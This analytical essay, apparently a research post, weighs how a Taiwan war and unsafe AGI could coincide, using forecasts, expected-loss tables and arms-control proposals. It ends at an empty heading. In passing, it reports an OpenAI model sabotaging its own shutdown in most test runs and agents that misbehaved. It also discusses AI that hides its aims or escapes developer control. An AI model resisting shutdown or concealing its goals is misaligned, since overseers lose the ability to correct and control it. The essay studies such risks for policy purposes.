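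Equal compute would matter even more than the shrinking lead suggests. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is only two months ahead when it slows down, and it quickly loses that lead. It recovers because it has five times DeepCent's compute. If a war left both sides with equal compute, a developer that stopped to fix its model might never catch up, and its managers would know this when deciding whether to stop.

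Several decisions could prevent this. Washington could refuse to loosen export controls as part of a peace settlement. American companies could secure their models against spies. Most importantly, the two governments could slow down together, which might be easier if neither were ahead. In the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, China begs for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning. Nobody could make that argument if the two countries were tied. But each government would need to check that the other had stopped, just after fighting a war with it.

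The US and China might also end up equal with much less compute. Another commenter expects that a halt in trade between them would badly damage both economies, and that attacks on power grids would delay AI in both countries. If their data centres lost power, neither country would be close to AGI.

### What wargames and scenarios can show

A single wargame is very weak evidence of how a real crisis would end. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game with two American teams, one led by people and one by AI. The human team acted aggressively early on, sending escorts with ships to run a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. The AI team was more cautious, and China invaded. This might mean that firmness deters China, but it might equally mean that the players on the Chinese side had a different discussion the second time, and two games are too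 few to tell.

AI makes it easier to play many more war games. After an exercise with human players, Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a Taiwan war set in 2030. In 100 runs, China won 32% of the time and the United States 21%. When they gave the United States more nuclear weapons meant for a regional war, including intermediate-range missiles and bombs carried by aircraft, China won 19% and the United States 35%. They recommend that Washington expand this part of its arsenal. But the same model played both sides every time, following a theory of escalation that Keay and Peters supplied, so the runs can't show whether Xi would do what GPT-5.1 did, though they show fairly well how the model acts under that theory.

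Some evidence suggests that he might not. Lamparth and colleagues also had AI models play their naval game as teams of simulated people, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at playing a character. But a war over Taiwan could depend on the character of two or three leaders, and a simulation that can't represent character leaves out one of the main causes. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which describes similar simulations of a Taiwan conflict in 2030, says they are meant for exploration, not prediction.

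Games are a good way to explore. War on the Rocks argues that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how players reach their decisions. Players may find that nobody knows whom to call, or that two departments have incompatible plans. Governments use games this way. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, told TIME that the White House began planning for AGI in 2022, and that officials worked through how American and Chinese moves might affect each other. The details of that planning are secret.

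Written scenarios are useful in a similar way, because the author has to say what happens next and can't just write that "tensions rise". Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests reading it both as a forecast and as persuasive fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, acknowledge how much they guessed. In their story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything in about a year, though they think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If it took five years, TSMC could by then be packaging chips in Arizona, and the Chinese hawks would have a much weaker case for attacking Taiwan.

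## Estimates of how likely both are

Forecasters have published many estimates of the chance of a Taiwan war and of when AGI will arrive. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance of unsafe AGI given a Taiwan war, or of the chance that both will happen. Any joint figure has to be derived from estimates made for other purposes, and those allow a wide range of answers.

### Forecasts of a Taiwan war

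The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (2026), published in March, reported that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. The agencies think Beijing would prefer to take the island without fighting, and that Chinese officials know a landing would carry a high risk of failure. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war for Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). Both assessments can be right, since China can build the ability to win a war by 2027 without planning to invade that year.

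The agencies gave no probability, and their statement about 2027 covers an invasion but not a blockade. Plans can also change quickly. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* points out that forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine appeared only about six months beforehand.

In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, published in Fortune in October, Liu (2026) calls the 2027 countdown a mirage. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, when people there expected war. Fujian is now building railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen. Liu thinks a government preparing for imminent war would not build these. This is reasonable evidence against a war in the next year or two, although railways and airports can also be used to move troops. But it mostly counts against the 2027 date,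 and forecasters place most of the risk after that.

In December 2025, Lin, Hart and colleagues polled 79 former US officials and China specialists for *Surveying the Experts* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. 41% thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, 24% thought it was lower and the rest saw no change. These answers don't give a probability of war, because an expert who thought the risk had risen from 1% to 2% would have answered the same way as one who thought it had risen from 20% to 40%.

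Forecasting sites give probabilities of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* opened in 2022 on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. An invasion counts only if China sends at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule, so a blockade alone would not qualify. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a play-money market that will settle the same way as the Metaculus question. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks a market on Polymarket, where people bet real money.

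The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024) covers only the next six months but includes a blockade. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports its forecasters' answer for the six months from November 2025.

| Source | Date of forecast | What counts | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack | Six months | 1% |
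| Metaculus | November 2025 | Invasion | Before 2028 | 10% |
| Orrery (Polymarket) | July 2026 | Invasion | Before 2028 | 13% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Invasion | Before 2030 | 30% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Invasion | Before 2030 | 32% |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Invasion | Before 2035 | 41% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Blockade | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Blockade | Before 2035 | 70% |

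If a blockade counts as war, these figures imply a chance of war before 2030 of at least 40%. But the blockade figures come from only 90 forecasters and are hard to reconcile with RAND's. A risk of 1% every six months from November 2025 would add up to about 8% by 2030. Reaching 40% would take about 6% every six months. It seems more likely that the two groups disagree, or that people give higher numbers when the deadline is far away, than that the Metaculus forecasters expect the risk to rise steeply.

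The invasion forecasts are also unstable. Metaculus' figure for 2028 halved between July and November 2025, so its older figures for 2030 and 2035 may be too high. A comment on the Manifold market quotes a 2025 forecast by the group Sentinel, whose members gave a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030, with individual estimates ranging from 20% to 70%.

### Forecasts of AGI and of AI catastrophe

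AGI forecasts go out of date even faster, and the 2023 expert survey's estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 already looks late. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had median forecasts for superintelligence in the 2030s, though their models still implied a substantial chance that it would arrive before 2030.

*Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that asked people to estimate the chance of AI causing a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. AI specialists put it at 12%, while "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, put it at 2%. Neither group has a record on questions that take most of a century to settle, so it is hard to know which estimate to trust. The estimates are also at least three years old, and AI has advanced a great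 deal since.

These figures don't measure the chance of unsafe AGI. A company could deploy AGI without knowing how to control it and avoid disaster by luck. A disaster could also come from people misusing AI that worked as they intended.

### Why the figures can't simply be multiplied

Manifold's 32% is for an invasion before 2030, while the specialists' 12% is for an AI catastrophe at any time before 2100. Multiplying them gives 3.8%, which would include an invasion in 2028 and an unrelated AI disaster in 2090. It would leave out a blockade followed by AGI that escaped human control but killed fewer than 10% of people.

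The multiplication also assumes that the two events are independent, because neither figure is conditional on the other event. McGuire and Ottinger report that Metaculus forecasters gave a 62% chance that the United States would intervene if China invaded. If that figure applies to an invasion before 2030, multiplying it by 32% gives about a 20% chance that China invades by then and the United States intervenes. Nobody has supplied an equivalent conditional figure for AI.

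Existing estimates of each risk may rest on unstated assumptions about the other. Metaculus users listed new landing barges, Xi's re-election and Taiwan's domestic politics as key factors for an invasion. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects Beijing to consider its army's readiness, Taiwan's actions and whether the United States would fight. Neither list includes AI, which suggests that these forecasts are mostly about a war over Taiwan itself. If the race to AGI adds a motive for war, the forecasts may be too low.

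AI forecasters mostly leave out war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that even the "all-things-considered" forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, don't mention a conflict over Taiwan. A forecast that ignores war is in effect an estimate for a world at peace. Suppose the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2047 is conditional on peace, the chance of war is 41%, and a war would halve the chance of AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by 2047 is then about 40%. The chance of both war and AGI is about 10%, compared with the 20% given by multiplying the published figures.

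Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already included the effect of the AGI race in their war figure, so adding a separate allowance for the race would count that effect twice.

### Estimates that link the two

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 75% chance that a severe war would delay AGI past 2043. This is the closest published estimate to a probability of AGI given a war, but it isn't specific to Taiwan and doesn't cover safety.

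The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is closer to the subject. Its creator wanted to know whether military research spending would speed AI up by more than the loss of chips would slow it down. In December 2025, traders there saw an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI sooner.

Only 15 people had traded in the market, with play money. If there is no war, it will be cancelled and nobody will win or lose, so traders have little reason to study the question. If there is a war, the creator plans to resolve it using a Metaculus forecast of when AGI will arrive, but that forecast could move for other reasons in the same weeks, such as the release of a much better model. The creator was also open to changing the rules. The 18% therefore shows that a few people expect the chip shortage to matter more, which is plausible. It doesn't show how long the delay would be,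 and AGI that arrived later could still be less safe.

McGuire and Ottinger offer the only estimate of how much an invasion would add to the risk of AI catastrophe, though they combine it with biological catastrophe. McGuire, who did the analysis, is a successful amateur forecaster who claims no expertise on war and describes the inputs as made up. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance of an AI or biological catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, of which AI accounts for 7 points.
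2. People could prevent 40% of that risk.
3. International coordination accounts for 75% of what they could prevent.
4. US–China cooperation accounts for 65% of that coordination.
5. An invasion would reduce the prospects for cooperation by 33%.

Multiplying these gives an extra 0.64 percentage points of risk. If AI accounts for a proportional share of that increase, an invasion would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 7% to about 7.5%, so the link between the two is weak. But the calculation covers only lost cooperation. McGuire deliberately leaves out a wartime rush to build AI, which would add to the danger, and the calculation also omits the loss of chips, which might reduce it.

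McGuire then adds the 0.6 points for AI and biological risks to 0.9 points for nuclear war, making 1.5 in total. But McGuire has already multiplied the nuclear figure by a 37% chance of invasion, while the AI and biological figure applies only if the invasion happens. On McGuire's inputs, an actual invasion would add about 3.1 points of risk, so the 1.5 total is less than half of what it should be for that case. The possibility of an invasion adds about 1.2 points today.

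In October 2025, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave a 59% chance that, before 2030, some state would attack another, or openly threaten to, because of its progress in AI. Ten people had traded on the question, and a threat between any two countries would count, so the figure is very weak evidence about Taiwan.

### The range for the joint probability

The published estimates of AI catastrophe run to 2100, so the estimate for war has to cover the same period. Metaculus gives a 41% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2035. Since that period falls within the longer one, anyone who accepts this forecast must put the chance of an invasion before 2100 at 41% or more.

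With the specialists' figure of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, the chance of both a catastrophe and an invasion by then is at most 12%, because it cannot exceed the chance of the rarer event. It could be as low as zero unless the chance of an invasion is above 88%. With the superforecasters' figure, the range is zero to 2%.

| Estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
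|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 12% | 0% | At least 4.9% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2% | 0% | At least 0.8% | 2% |

The AI estimate sets the upper limit in both rows. A better invasion forecast would lower that limit only if it fell below the chance of an AI catastrophe. Settling the sixfold disagreement between specialists and superforecasters about AI catastrophe would narrow the range much more.

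The limit would probably be higher for unsafe AGI, because AGI can be unsafe without killing anyone. If the chance of unsafe AGI this century were 33% (an invented figure), the chance of both could be as high as 33%.

### How the answer depends on which comes first

The joint probability is the sum of two different histories:

P(both) = P(war first) × P(unsafe AGI later | war first) + P(unsafe AGI first) × P(war later | unsafe AGI first)

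In one case, a war changes how people build AGI. In the other, AGI already exists when the question of war arises, and it may have caused a war or made one impossible.

How much each history contributes depends heavily on when AGI arrives. The figures above imply about a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028, 32% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. To see how much the timing of AGI matters, suppose that all of the specialists' 12% risk of AI catastrophe falls at a single date, that a catastrophe would rule out a later invasion, and that the two risks are otherwise independent.

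| Date of any AI catastrophe | Chance of an invasion before it | Chance of both | Highest possible chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 10% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Start of 2030 | 32% | 3.8% | 12% |
| Start of 2035 | 41% | 4.9% | 12% |

The risk of AI catastrophe is the same in every row, but the chance of both is four times higher with the latest date than with the earliest because a later date leaves more time for a war to happen first. The assumption that a catastrophe prevents war is extreme. If an AI disaster in 2028 instead made an invasion certain, the chance of both would be 12%.

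A war that comes first also changes the risk of AI catastrophe. If the 12% in the bottom row is treated as the risk without a war, the chance of both would fall to about 2.5% if the war halved that risk by destroying chip factories, and rise to nearly 10% if the war doubled it by making governments hurry.

If the American agencies and Liu are right about 2027, and AGI arrives within two or three years, AGI will probably come before any war. The most relevant danger would then be an attack by one government to keep its monopoly on AGI, or by the other to break it. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, a war unrelated to AI is much more likely to come first.

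### Questions that forecasters could answer

The most useful single forecasting question would have five possible answers for a fixed date, such as the end of 2040: a war followed by unsafe AGI, unsafe AGI followed by a war, only a war, only unsafe AGI, or neither. Exactly one of these will be true, so the question would still have an answer if there were no war. The probabilities forecasters gave each answer would also be enough to calculate the chance of either danger given the other.

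Some further questions would help to explain the answers:

- If China invades before 2035, when will AGI arrive? What if it only blockades Taiwan, or does neither?
- If a war destroys most of Taiwan's advanced chip factories, how likely is unsafe AGI by 2040? What if the factories survive?
- If AGI arrives after a war has begun, how likely is it to be unsafe, compared with AGI that arrives in peacetime?
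- If AGI arrives before any war, how likely is a war in the following five years?

The answers still wouldn't prove that one event causes the other. In June 2026, Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* showed a 10% chance of invasion if China renounced force and 41% if it didn't. The promise itself probably wouldn't lower the risk that much, because a government willing to make it is already less likely to attack. Similarly, unsafe AGI might be more likely after a war only because wars tend to happen when the race is tense. Forecasters could test this by comparing the risk of unsafe AGI after a war that Beijing had planned for years with the risk after one that grew out of a collision at sea, since the accidental war is weaker evidence about how tense the race was.

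Unsafe AGI also needs a definition that a judge could apply. *AI Warning Signs* uses the United Nations definition of aggression and counts an attack only if the attacker openly gives AI as the reason. This strict wording makes the question easy to settle, but it would exclude an attack on Taiwan meant to slow American AI if the attacking government said it was fighting separatists. For unsafe AGI, a panel of engineers could decide whether a deployed system had acted for more than a week in ways that its developer could not stop. This test would miss a system that was hiding its aims, so the estimates would probably be too low.

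Forecasters also can't collect winnings after a catastrophe that kills them, so they have little incentive to get the worst cases right. Questions about the first six months of a blockade would avoid this problem. For example, forecasters could predict whether Washington would waive safety tests for new models, whether it would move computing power from several companies to one, and whether it and Beijing would keep exchanging warnings about AI accidents.

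## What correlation implies for racing and restraint

If a Taiwan war and unsafe AGI were alternatives, a government could defend racing as the price of peace, or accept more risk of war as the price of keeping AI under control. If racing raises both dangers, neither defence works and racing needs some other justification. The case for restraint then has four premises:

1. Racing makes a Taiwan war more likely than restraint would.
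2. Racing makes unsafe AGI more likely than restraint would.
3. Governments can achieve the kind of restraint in question.
4. The benefits of racing are worth less than the harm expected from the two added dangers.

If all four hold, governments should choose restraint. The argument requires only that racing makes war and unsafe AGI each more likely than restraint would. It works even if neither danger causes or depends on the other.

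### Comparing expected losses

A policy's expected loss is the sum of each outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. In the invented example below, restraint means a slowdown that both countries keep to. A Taiwan war counts as a loss of 1 and unsafe AGI as a loss of 5. Having both adds 2 more, because a country damaged by war would be less able to cope with an AI system it couldn't control.

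| | Chance under racing | Chance under restraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Unsafe AGI | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2 more |
| Expected loss | 1.23 | 0.70 | |

For racing, the sum is:

0.15 × 1 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.23

Racing is worse than restraint by 0.53. Of that gap, 0.40 comes from the higher chance of unsafe AGI, 0.07 from the higher chance of war, and 0.06 from the two disasters coinciding. The 0.06 arises mostly because racing makes each disaster more likely. If the disasters were independent under each policy, racing would still make a double disaster about three times as likely and the gap would be 0.51, so dependence adds only 0.02.

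Critics of the race therefore don't have to show that a war would lead to unsafe AGI, which is the hardest link to establish. The coincidence of both disasters would matter as much as everything else combined only if it added about 16 to the loss instead of 2.

Knowing that war and unsafe AGI are correlated is more useful to a government that is already at war. Under racing, the chance of unsafe AGI is 19% without a war and 27% with one. An official who learned that fighting had begun would have reason to protect safety testing and any channel for AI warnings, even though it would be too late to choose whether to race.

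### What the benefits of racing would have to be

On these numbers, racing is justified if its benefits are worth more than 0.53, or about half the harm of a Taiwan war. Supporters of racing most often cite a lower chance that China gets AGI first and uses it to dominate other countries. If Chinese dominance would be as bad as unsafe AGI, racing would break even by cutting the probability of that dominance by about 11 percentage points. If Chinese dominance would be permanent and four times as bad as unsafe AGI, a cut of 3 points would be enough. So someone can accept that racing raises both dangers and still favour it, if they are fairly sure it would keep China from winning.

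There are reasons to discount that benefit. China may speed up in response, which would leave the odds of winning about the same. Coming first is worth nothing if nobody can control the resulting AI. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

Racing could also bring the benefits of AGI sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* predicts that leaders will start thinking about life extension at about the same time as extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

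The added risk from racing can easily outweigh this argument, though the argument is serious. In the example, racing raises the chance of unsafe AGI by 8 percentage points. If one in ten cases of unsafe AGI killed everyone, that increase would mean about 64 million expected deaths, as many as nearly 11 years of delay would cause. Slowing down for a year or two would then prevent far more deaths than it caused. If only one case in a hundred killed everyone, a slowdown of more than about a year would cause more deaths than it prevented.

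### If unsafe AGI would make war irrelevant

Some people think unsafe AGI would be so bad that a war would add nothing to the loss. War would then matter only if unsafe AGI were avoided. The probability of war without unsafe AGI is 0.11 under racing and 0.07 under restraint. If unsafe AGI is still a loss of 5, the expected loss is 1.11 under racing and 0.67 under restraint. Under this assumption, overlap between the disasters slightly reduces the expected loss, because a war that coincides with unsafe AGI adds no further loss.

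If the loss from unsafe AGI is much larger than the loss from war, restraint is still the better policy, but war hardly affects the comparison. At a loss of 100 from unsafe AGI, the gap between the policies is 8.04, of which war contributes 0.04. Removing all risk of war from a race would be worth about as much as cutting the chance of unsafe AGI by a tenth of a percentage point. People who hold this view should care about Taiwan mainly because of what a war would do to AI development. They would also accept a much higher risk of war in exchange for slightly safer AI, as in the lesser-evil argument.

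The assumption is reasonable if everyone dies soon after the war begins. It is less reasonable if the war comes in 2030 and the catastrophe in 2045, because the people killed in Taiwan would have lost fifteen years of life. It also doesn't fit cases where humanity survives unsafe AGI.

### When one country slows down alone

The weakest of the four premises is that governments can achieve restraint. The comparison above is between the expected losses from a race and those from a slowdown by both countries, but Washington can only decide for itself.

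Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive and only the first project to build it matters. Suppose also that a hurried American project has a 20% chance of producing unsafe AGI, a careful American project 10% and a Chinese project 25%. If the United States races, it has an 80% chance of coming first, so the overall risk of unsafe AGI is 21%. If it slows down alone and its chance of coming first falls to 50%, the risk falls to 17.5%. If its chance falls to 20%, the risk rises to 22%.

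On these numbers, a unilateral American slowdown reduces the danger as long as the United States keeps at least a 27% chance of coming first. If the Chinese project were no more dangerous than a hurried American one, such a slowdown could never increase the danger. The usual objection, that coming second is unsafe, therefore needs evidence that Chinese developers would be less careful than hurried American ones.

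A unilateral US slowdown could raise or lower the risk of war. China would have less reason to attack before the United States pulled ahead. But a smaller US lead might deter China less, and if China seemed about to overtake, Washington would instead have a reason to strike first. A long unilateral pause therefore doesn't reliably reduce both the risk of war and the risk of unsafe AI, and might increase both.

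OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were too brief to do much harm on either count. Better security at AI companies might even preserve the US lead by making models harder to steal. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. The unilateral ones make sense at least until they begin to sacrifice a large part of the lead.

### When an agreement might be broken

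A slowdown by both countries avoids these problems only if both keep to it. Suppose one side secretly cheats, and the other finds out late and rushes to catch up. If the chance of war were then 0.17, the chance of unsafe AGI 0.24 and the chance of both 0.05, the expected loss would be 1.47, higher than if they had raced from the start.

If p is the chance that the agreement holds, signing it beats racing when:

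0.70p + 1.47(1 − p) < 1.23

This gives p > 0.31, so an agreement that was more likely to fail than to hold could still be worth signing. But if cheating also gave the cheater a decisive lead, and this added another 1 to the loss, the agreement would need a 70% chance of holding. Much of the disagreement about treaties is about whether cheating would only restart the race or lead to defeat.

Inspection makes cheating on an agreement less attractive and limits the damage by revealing any cheating early. If the honest side could always detect cheating soon enough to be no worse off than in a race, any chance of success would make the agreement worth trying.

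### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

Whether either government would want such an agreement depends on how it sees the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, played once, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. But whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage.

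Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough in AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because Abraham and colleagues found that the threat of lasting retaliation could sustain restraint. The two models differ in what a country can do to its rival. Sabotage can leave the victim weaker in later rounds, so the threat of later retaliation may not deter it.

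Cooperation becomes possible in the last of Root's games, which includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year, for example, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 33%.

The table illustrates the change with invented payoffs, not Root's. On the right, shared risks lower each country's payoff by 3 in every outcome except mutual cooperation.

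| This country's choice | Rival cooperates, no shared risk | Rival sabotages, no shared risk | Rival cooperates, shared risk | Rival sabotages, shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Without the shared risk, a country always scores one point more by sabotaging than by cooperating. When the risk is shared, it does best by matching its rival's choice to cooperate or sabotage. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

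*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that the real race may be a stag hunt too. If so, each government mainly needs assurance that the other will cooperate, and inspections could provide that. But the post's author notes in a comment that both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm from losing and the chance of catastrophe is very low. Inspections can't help if neither government wants an agreement. Trump reportedly thinks fears about AI are overblown, so persuading him that the danger is real may have to come before discussing how to verify a slowdown.

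### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Most proposals for managing the race address one danger much more than the other. The table shows the likely direction of each proposal's effect on each danger, compared with an unmanaged race.

| Approach | Risk of a Taiwan war | Risk of unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to sabotage a rival's AI | Probably higher | Lower if the threats deter, higher if they cause haste |
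| Promises not to attack, with resilience | Lower | Little change |
| Resilience and military defence | Lower | Little change |
| Verified limits on AI development | Lower if they hold | Lower if they hold |
| Limits agreed among companies | Unclear | Lower if companies can't evade them |
| US–China talks of 2026 | Slightly lower | Little change |

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly disrupting its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage such a project in any case, because a rival would threaten their survival whether it controlled a superintelligence or lost control of one.

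If the threat prevented the most reckless projects without anyone carrying it out, the reduced danger from AI could be worth some risk of war. In the earlier example, suppose MAIM cut the chance of unsafe AGI from 20% to 16% but raised the chance of war from 15% to 25%. If the chance of both happening stayed at 4%, the expected loss would be 1.13, compared with 1.23 for an ordinary race and only 0.70 for mutual restraint.

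In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr, a RAND analyst, restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland. Spies probably couldn't measure a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for when to strike. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other.

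MAIM also differs from the nuclear deterrence on which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled it in depending on the ability to strike first. Mazarr points out that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first was pointless.

These objections are persuasive about bombing, but less so about covert sabotage, which states might hope to keep below the level of war. The difference matters for Taiwan because a Chinese government that wanted to carry out the threat by force would find American data centres numerous and far away, but the chip plants few, close and outside American territory. A doctrine that treats attacks on AI infrastructure as normal could therefore make an attack on Taiwan easier to contemplate.

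The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the logic of deterrence fails for AGI, and that states instead have an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before a rival can deploy one. That follows if the winner's monopoly would be almost permanent, as the article assumes. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter an AGI power, a state could survive coming second and would have much less reason to launch early. But a government under threat of sabotage would still have a reason to hurry and to hide its work, neither of which helps with safety.

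### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, with four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI.
- Better intelligence would track Chinese progress and detect misuse or loss of control.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- Society would become harder to damage, through stronger cybersecurity, dispersed data centres and plans for working through disruption.

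Mazarr calls this "mutual restraint", but countries would refrain only from attacking a rival's AI, not from developing their own. The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers a chance of total dominance. Biology and strategy, for example, may be too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly, and factories would still need years to turn its discoveries into products. The greater danger would come from a long series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist attack with a new pathogen or harm caused by a model acting on its own. OpenAI's misbehaving agents fit this description fairly well, since they alarmed governments without shifting the balance of power.

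If Mazarr is right about the pace, the plan should make war less likely, because a slow shift in power gives China much less reason to attack. Mazarr accepts that the promises themselves would add only modest reassurance, given how little the two governments trust each other. If Mazarr is wrong and AI suddenly starts improving itself very quickly, the promises would come under pressure just when they were most needed.

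The plan would do less about unsafe AGI. It calls for work on alignment and control, and a more resilient society would survive accidents better. But it also calls for the United States to keep up, and if China does the same, the two will be in a close race, which leaves little time for caution.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could get through the transition to AGI however it unfolded. The strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down. It should reduce the risk of war by making an attack less rewarding. It would reduce the risk of unsafe AGI only indirectly, if leaders who felt more secure were less inclined to rush.

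In the invented example, suppose a strategy cut the chance of war from 15% to 8% and the chance of both disasters from 4% to 2%, but left the chance of unsafe AGI at 20%. The expected loss would be 1.12. The improvement would be only about a fifth of what mutual restraint would bring, but it is still worth having, particularly because Washington could carry out much of the strategy without China's consent.

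Hsiao's recommendation to Washington, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is also mainly about war. Hsiao wants the United States to use its dependence on Taiwan's suppliers to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing. Doing so would not make AI less safe. But if Hsiao is right that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has little to do with economics, a business case will persuade Americans more easily than Xi.

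### Verified limits

Limits on AI development that both countries could verify would address both dangers. They could give engineers more time and spare each government the fear of a sudden breakthrough by the other. Rendall and colleagues list several proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium. Recent ones include *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, and *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) by the philosopher William MacAskill.

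Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would sign such an agreement to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey it, and Chinese officials to make sure that Chinese companies don't. They say inspectors couldn't help much, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools and to develop AI as fast as possible.

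An agreement would have to make up for the asymmetry between the two legal systems. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for decades after the 1972 ban, which shows how badly a treaty without inspections can fail. But inspections have sometimes worked. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, although Washington much later accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

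The argument about inspecting models also misses the main target of most proposed limits. Nobody can tell from a model's files what someone will use it for. A limit on the largest training runs would depend on counting chips and measuring electricity, which is much easier. Dodge and Hochberg reply that chips already leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers whose destination they had allegedly misrepresented, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. (These examples come from a section that Dodge and Hochberg say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote.)

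That evidence counts against their own plan too. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could use similar methods to check compliance with an agreement. If it can't, export controls won't preserve the American lead for long. An agreement could also give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which export controls don't provide.

Dodge and Hochberg's plan would probably raise the risk of unsafe AGI by leaving less time for testing. They expect the plan to help deter China, but trying to open a large and lasting lead would also give Beijing more reason to attack. They note that one of OpenAI's models sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs and see this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but it seems at least as good a reason not to develop it as fast as possible.

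Verified limits have other weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so limits on chips may provide only temporary safety. A dispute about cheating could also become a crisis, especially if one side threatened to destroy a suspicious data centre. The resilience that Mazarr recommends makes inspection harder, because hidden and dispersed computers are hard to count as well as hard to attack. The two countries could disperse their data centres and still declare their locations, but each would then have to trust the other not to use the list for targeting.

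### Limits agreed among companies

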